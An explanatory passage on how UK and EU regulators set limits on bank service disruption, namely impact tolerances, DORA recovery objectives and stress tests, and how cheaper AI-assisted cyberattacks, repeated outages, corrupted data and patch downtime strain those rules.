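The British limit is the impact tolerance, which regulators define as the "maximum tolerable level of disruption" to an important business service. The Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA published the rules in March 2021 and brought them into force a year later. Firms then had until 31 March 2025 to be able to stay within their tolerances during severe but plausible disruptions. A firm must state each tolerance as a length of time and can add other measures, such as the number of customers who lose the service. The tolerance applies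 to the service itself, so if a bank's main payment system fails but a backup keeps payments running, the bank has used none of its tolerance.

Under Article 12 of DORA, a firm sets two objectives for each function. The recovery time objective is the target time for restoring the function after a failure, and the recovery point objective limits how much recent data the firm can lose. With a recovery point objective of 15 minutes, a bank whose systems fail at noon must be able to restore its records as they stood at 11:45 or later. If it handles 500,000 payments a day at an even rate, it could lose its records of about 5,200 of them. In setting both objectives, the firm must consider whether the function is critical and how its failure would affect the market.

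Clearing houses, securities depositories and payment systems face a stricter target. The *Principles for Financial Market Infrastructures*, issued in 2012 by international committees of central banks and securities regulators, state that critical IT systems should be able to resume within two hours of a disruption. Infrastructures should also complete settlement by the end of the day, even in extreme circumstances. The Commission put the two-hour limit into Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774 for central counterparties and securities depositories, and it expects trading venues to resume within about two hours with almost no loss of data.

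The limit is short because the amounts are large. Britain's securities depository settles more than £1 trillion of transactions a day, according to the Bank of England's annual report on supervising market infrastructures (2026). If the depository settled them evenly over ten hours, a two-hour outage would delay more than £200 billion.

| Measure | Who uses it | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Impact tolerance | UK banks, insurers and market infrastructures | The disruption of a service, in time and sometimes also in value, volume or customers |
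| Recovery time objective | Firms under DORA | The time taken to restore a function |
| Recovery point objective | Firms under DORA | The recent data lost, counted in minutes or hours before the failure |
| Two-hour target | Market infrastructures | The time before critical operations resume |

### How a firm sets its tolerance

A firm is supposed to find the point at which further disruption would do intolerable harm and set its tolerance there. The factors in FCA guidance include how many customers would suffer, how vulnerable they are, how much money they could lose, what would happen to their data, and whether the disruption could spread to other firms. The firm should also allow for peak demand. The PRA is more concerned with the firm's own safety and the stability of the financial system, so a bank that answers to both regulators may set two tolerances for one service.

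Suppose a bank's payment service goes down. For the first few hours, most customers manage with cash or a card from another bank. After a day, some cannot buy food and some employers have missed payday. After two days, small businesses are failing to pay their suppliers, who may bank elsewhere. If the bank judges that the harm becomes intolerable after 24 hours on a payday, it should set its tolerance at 24 hours, even if customers could cope for longer on a quiet Sunday.

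Time alone is a crude measure of disruption, because a bank may recover part of a service well before the rest. *Bolstering resilience*, a summary of effective recovery practices by the accountancy firm MHA, describes firms that also consider the value, volume and types of payments and the people who depend on them. A bank that measures its tolerance this way can plan how to use limited capacity. If it can process only 30% of its normal payments after six hours, it might send wages and house purchases first and leave transfers between a customer's own accounts until the next day.

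How long a bank may be down does not depend on what caused the failure. A customer who cannot pay the rent is harmed just as much whether the attacker spent $85 on an AI model or $5,000 on an expert. Cheaper attacks therefore give a bank no reason to lengthen its tolerance. A bank that cannot recover in time has to improve its recovery. The Bank of England takes this position with market infrastructures. It expects them to stay within their tolerances even in the upper range of extreme but plausible cyber scenarios, and to produce a funded plan with clear dates where they cannot.

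A better argument for shortening some tolerances is that one flaw in shared software could stop several banks at once. The invented bank chose 24 hours partly because its customers could use other banks for a while. If several banks were down, many customers would have nowhere else to go, and the harm would become intolerable sooner.

### What cheaper attacks change

Cheaper attacks could make a bank rely on its recovery plan more often. Suppose the plan restores payments within the bank's tolerance nine times out of ten. With one serious outage every five years, the bank would exceed its tolerance about once in 50 years, but with four a year, it would do so about once every two and a half years. A board could accept a one-in-ten failure rate for rare outages, but would find it hard to defend for frequent ones.

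Some counts of serious incidents are already rising. Liz Oakes, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, said in a May 2026 speech that the NCSC reported more than 200 nationally significant cyber incidents in 2025, up from 89 in 2024. Firms reported more cyber incidents to the FCA in October 2026 than in any other month of the previous year and a half (Shepherd, 2026, *Financial watchdogs urge banks to bolster cyber resilience*). The NCSC's figures cover every sector, and firms may have become better at reporting. Neither count shows how many incidents stopped a service or involved AI, so four serious outages a year at one bank remains a hypothetical case.

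British firms must stay within their tolerances in severe but plausible scenarios, and the FPC thinks AI may have made more severe scenarios plausible. In the Bank of England's July 2026 *Financial Stability Report*, it warned that faster, larger and more closely connected disruptions had become more credible, and set out three possible futures.

In the best scenario, defenders keep up with attackers but have to patch continuously, and some patches cause outages. In the middle one, large firms defend themselves well, but a smaller supplier that many of them share fails or shuts its service down as a precaution. In the worst, the backlog of unrepaired flaws rises sharply, attackers hit several firms at once, and suppliers cannot help all their customers at the same time.

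A recovery plan that looks sound on paper could fail if many banks need the same supplier at once. A bank may assume that its database supplier will have engineers at work within two hours, which is reasonable if the bank is the only victim. If 15 other banks are calling the same supplier, the bank may wait a day. To make its recovery time realistic, it would have to keep enough skilled people of its own or pay the supplier for guaranteed priority.

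The FPC also advised firms not to assume that well-defended targets would stay beyond the reach of AI models.

### Exercises that measure recovery

A threat-led test usually ends before recovery would begin, because testers must not deliberately interrupt a critical function. The test therefore does not show whether the bank would need six hours or six days to restart its payment system.

The test can still show whether a bank's recovery target is realistic. Banks restore damaged systems from back-up copies, so an attacker who wants to cause lasting damage will try to destroy them too. The control team can make the back-up system one of the flags. If the red team reaches it and has the power to delete data, a recovery time that assumes intact back-ups is too optimistic. The testers don't have to delete anything to establish this.

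Article 11 of DORA separately requires firms to test their continuity and recovery plans at least once a year, and all but the smallest must include cyberattacks and switches to back-up systems in these tests. The tests are usually more predictable than an attack, because the bank chooses the date and the systems, and the staff who will restore them know what is coming.

In its 2024 cyber resilience stress test, the ECB asked 109 banks how they would respond if an attack got past every preventive measure and severely damaged the databases of their core systems. All of them answered a questionnaire and sent documents as evidence. A sample of 28 also had to actually recover their IT systems, and supervisors visited them to check the results. The ECB concluded in July 2024 that banks had response and recovery frameworks but still had work to do, including on meeting their own recovery objectives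 and assessing their dependence on suppliers.

The ECB published no results for individual banks, and about three-quarters of the banks did not have to restore anything. The test also predates the models that caused alarm in 2026, but that matters less than it would for a test of outer defences, because rebuilding a destroyed database takes roughly the same work whoever destroyed it. But attackers with better tools could destroy more databases at once, which a test of one core system would not capture.

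The Bank of England's cyber stress tests focus on how disruption spreads from one firm to another. In its 2022 test, the Bank wanted to know whether firms could still complete retail payments on the day they were due if data were corrupted. In the voluntary, exploratory 2024 test, the Bank says it asked providers and users of wholesale services to model a suspected cyberattack that affected the settlement of transactions. In that situation, other firms have to decide whether to keep sending transactions to an infrastructure that may be compromised, a decision a bank would not face when rehearsing its own recovery.

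For 2026 the Bank renamed the exercise the Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test and chose a long disruption at a major cloud company as the scenario. The 2027 test will include a frontier AI scenario, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026), and will examine how individual firms and the whole sector restore services. In a survey by the Bank and the FCA, 88% of responding firms expected frontier AI's cyber abilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years.

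| Exercise | What has failed | What firms do | Do they restore real systems? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat-led test | Nothing; the testers show what they could have stopped | Detect and respond to the red team | Seldom |
| Yearly recovery test under DORA | Systems that the firm chooses | Carry out their own recovery plans | Often, in part |
| ECB stress test, 2024 | Databases of core banking systems | Explain their response with evidence | 28 of 109 banks |
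| Bank of England stress test, 2024 | Settlement, after a suspected attack | Model the effects on themselves and others | No |

Hong Kong's planned testing framework for response and recovery may add to this list. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority had already asked banks to consider keeping a secure third copy of their data, out of reach of an attacker who damages the first two. A framework that made banks restore a service from that copy, and recorded how long it took, would supply the measurement that threat-led tests lack. A framework that only had banks describe their plans would add little to the questionnaires supervisors already use.

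Regulators could also connect the two kinds of exercise. A red team's report lists the machines the testers controlled, so it describes the damage a real attacker could have done. The bank could then build an isolated copy of those systems, treat them all as destroyed, and time its staff as they rebuild them. The scenario would come from evidence about the bank's own defences, and no customer would lose access. The copy would cost money, and restoring systems is easier without real customers, but the bank would have a recovery time to compare with its tolerance.

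The Bank of England is in a good position to try this. Besides planning the 2027 stress test, it is updating CBEST to reflect attackers' changing abilities, Business Quarter reports.

### Outages that each pass

An impact tolerance applies to one disruption at a time. If a bank's tolerance for payments is 24 hours, a 20-hour outage is within it, whether the bank has one such outage in five years or four in a single year.

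| Pattern of 20-hour outages | Average hours lost per year | Within a 24-hour tolerance each time? |
|---|---|---|
| One every five years | 4 | Yes |
| Four a year | 80 | Yes |

The customers of the bank with four outages a year lose 20 times as many hours, and the timing could make things much worse. If the four outages happened in a single week, with four hours of service between each one and the next, customers would have 12 hours of service in a 92-hour period. The disruption would last nearly four days even though no single outage exceeded the limit.

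The rules contain this gap because a tolerance is set on the assumption that a disruption has already happened, and it specifies how well the bank must recover. The likelihood of disruption is handled in a different part of risk management, where the board decides how much risk to accept and pays for defences accordingly. This separation stops a bank from neglecting recovery because an attack is unlikely. Leaving out frequency did little harm when serious outages were rare.

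The simplest remedy would be a second limit, on total downtime. If a bank could lose no more than 48 hours of payments in any twelve months, two outages of 20 hours would be within the limit and a third would exceed it. The regulators would also need to say how long a service must run normally before an outage counts as over. Otherwise, a bank could split one long outage into two shorter ones by restoring an unreliable service for a few hours.

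A hard limit might encourage bad decisions, however. A bank that had used 40 of its 48 hours would have a reason to restart a system too early, and it might hesitate to disconnect one that showed signs of an intrusion. Supervisors could avoid this by requiring a bank that exceeded the limit to explain the causes and review its tolerance, without automatically treating it as in breach. British firms must already review their tolerances every year and after relevant changes, and a run of outages could count as such a change.

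Supervisors already receive incident reports, so they may notice a bank with repeated outages even without a new limit on how often it may go down. But a published measure would let the bank's board anticipate the problem. The draft guidance on cyber risk that the Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA opened for consultation in November 2026 would not set such a limit, because it explains existing rules and adds none. It does cover recovery. Katharine Braddick, the chief executive of the PRA, said that regulators needed confidence that firms "can detect, contain and recover quickly from incidents", as Shepherd reports. Firms can comment until 26 February 2027.

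### Several services down together

Setting a separate tolerance for each service can also hide the effect of losing several at once. A bank may set a 24-hour tolerance for each of card payments, online transfers and cash machines, at least partly because customers can use the other two if one fails. If an attacker disables the system that checks customers' identities, all three may stop at once. Customers then cannot reach their money, so 24 hours is too long.

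The FCA already advises firms to consider the combined effect of several failures, particularly where services depend on the same resources. A bank could act on this by setting a shorter tolerance for those services as a group, say eight hours to restore at least one way of paying. It would then have to restore the identity system first, or keep one payment method that works without it. Threat-led tests can help identify these groups, because the red team's route often passes through a system that many services use.

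No single bank can set a tolerance for the whole sector. Since July, the FPC has asked whether firms' separate arrangements are enough or the industry needs shared options for recovering the most important services. In October the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group ran an industry-wide simulation of the failure of a global cloud provider. According to Business Quarter, the Bank scheduled another exercise for December, in which financial authorities would practise responding together to several AI-related incidents at once.

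The Committee has grown more concerned since the summer. In the Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026), it judged that cyber and operational risks had risen significantly and that shared dependencies could make disruption worse. Its reasons included advances in AI agents and open-weight models.

### Records that nobody trusts

A bank can restart a service on time but with the wrong data. This may be worse for customers than a longer outage, because a bank that pays out money based on false balances has to recover it later, sometimes from people who have already spent it.

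Recovery point objectives offer little protection against tampering with records. An objective of 15 minutes assumes that the copy made 15 minutes before the failure is sound, which is normally true after a power cut. But an attacker who has been altering records for three weeks will have corrupted every copy made in that time, so the latest clean copy will be 21 days old. A bank with 500,000 payments a day would then have to check or re-enter 10.5 million payments. It could have made copies often enough to meet its objective and still have no reliable record of its customers' balances.

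Regulators have allowed for the danger of restarting too soon. Article 12 of DORA requires a firm to check and reconcile its data during recovery. The FCA's guidance is that firms need not resume a service within their tolerance if doing so would increase the harm to customers or markets. Under international guidance on cyber resilience from 2016, market infrastructures should still be able to meet the two-hour target, but should use judgement about when a restart is safe.

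These exceptions are sensible, but they leave the hardest kind of recovery without a time limit. A firm could keep its two-hour or 24-hour target for ordinary failures and set a separate, longer target for restoring verified data. Supervisors could at least test the longer target. It would also give firms a reason to verify data faster, for instance by storing daily totals in a separate system so that staff could find the last clean copy in hours.

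The British regulators' October 2025 paper on effective practices for cyber response and recovery covers capabilities of this kind, and the May 2026 joint statement on frontier AI told firms to consider those practices. The Bank of England expects market infrastructures to be able, among other things, to restore critical data from back-ups that nobody can alter or delete, rebuild critical applications and core infrastructure, and switch to a third facility or a stand-in service. They should also provide a minimum level of service for their most critical work while the full recovery continues. The Bank found that infrastructures had made uneven progress and told them to keep making their scenarios more severe.

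The FPC has asked whether regulators should expect still more of the systems that matter most to financial stability. The Bank of England gave two examples in the July report. One is a "bare metal rebuild", reinstalling everything on empty machines, in an environment isolated from the attacker. The other is a stand-in facility that keeps a minimum service running. The FPC has not said which firms would need either one, or how quickly it would have to work.

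The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial authorities from the G20 countries and beyond, has taken a similar position. Its chair, Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey, wrote to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors on 28 August 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*, he stressed the ability to restore critical systems and data from bare metal and told firms to prepare for disruption across several firms or shared suppliers. The FSB only advises, so any binding standard would have to come from national or EU authorities.

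A bank with 3,000 servers that can rebuild 50 an hour from bare metal needs 60 hours to rebuild them all, far more than a 24-hour tolerance allows. If it knows which 600 servers its payments depend on, it can rebuild those in 12 hours and has 12 more to load the data and check it. The bank therefore has to find out before an attack which machines each critical function needs. If it discovers late in the recovery that its payments also depend on an old file server, it will probably miss its target.

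After a bank repairs its systems, other banks and the payment systems may refuse to reconnect until they believe the intruder has gone. The Cross Market Operational Resilience Group has worked on a framework for reconnecting firms safely after a cyber disruption. A bank that has never agreed with its counterparties on what evidence they would accept could finish its repairs within the tolerance and still be unable to send a payment.

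### Planned downtime

Banks sometimes have to stop a service to patch it, and the number of patches is growing. In its May 2026 letter to the ECB, AFME argued that firms might have to adjust their "risk parameters (including service downtime)" and that supervisors should allow this. It also wanted the ECB to train its supervisory teams to waive expectations that no longer suited the new threat. AFME did not say how much more downtime firms needed, how much notice customers should get, or whether the change would be temporary.

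Planned downtime can be good for customers. Suppose a bank can close a dangerous flaw by stopping its payments for two hours on a Sunday night, and leaving the flaw open carries a 10% chance of a 20-hour outage. Both options mean an average of two hours of downtime, but the bank can schedule the closure so that customers can pay their bills on Saturday, while an attacker would be more likely to choose a payday.

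This is not a reason to lengthen tolerances. A bank that closes for two hours to install a patch uses only a twelfth of a 24-hour tolerance, so it can do this under the existing rules. A bank that needed more than 24 hours would harm its customers as much as an attacker who stopped payments for that long, except that the customers would have had some warning. The tolerance marks the point at which that harm becomes intolerable, whether a patch or an attack causes it.

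AFME's request makes more sense for other limits. A bank may have committed, internally or to its corporate customers, to keep a service available 99.9% of the time, which allows less than nine hours of downtime a year. Five two-hour closures would exceed that. Supervisors could accept a lower figure without changing the tolerance. A clearing house with a two-hour recovery target would find a long closure during trading hours much harder to justify, but it could often patch at night or at the weekend.

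An open-ended allowance for planned closures would soon cause customers considerable disruption. Weekly closures of three hours would total 156 hours a year, nearly twice as many as the four 20-hour outages. Most of those hours would do less harm, since customers could plan for them. But a total that left them out would hide much disruption, and a bank might be tempted to describe an emergency shutdown as planned. A reasonable allowance would therefore limit the hours per year, require notice, exclude peak times, and make banks report planned and unplanned downtime separately.

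Banks can instead pay for a second system, move customers to it while they patch the main one, and then move them back. This costs more than closing the service, and for some old core systems the second system may take years to build. Extra downtime would shift part of that cost to customers. If supervisors allow it, they could reasonably ask each bank for a date by which it will be able to patch its critical functions without closing them.

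The FPC has neither endorsed nor rejected AFME's request. It expects the financial system to need far more frequent and faster patching in all three of the futures it considered, and told firms to treat this as possibly lasting. It also described the outages that rushed patches cause as a risk to financial stability. It called for firms' processes for change, testing and recovery to keep pace safely, which is different from allowing them more time offline. In a joint statement in May 2026, the FCA likewise told firms to manage the operational risks of faster repairs.

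The stand-in facility that the FPC mentioned, a basic system that carries urgent payments during an attack, could also carry them while the main system is closed for a patch. Using it every few weeks would show whether it worked. Regular use would also expose it to the ordinary network more often, so it would have to be isolated enough to survive an attack on the bank's other systems.

Planned closures would be most dangerous if many banks chose the same night. A critical flaw in a widely used product would give them all a reason to close at once, and customers could no longer turn to another bank. Closing a shared service as a precaution is one way disruption spreads in the FPC's middle scenario. Supervisors would miss this risk if they granted allowances bank by bank. The authorities would need to know which banks were planning to close and when, and be able to ask some to wait.
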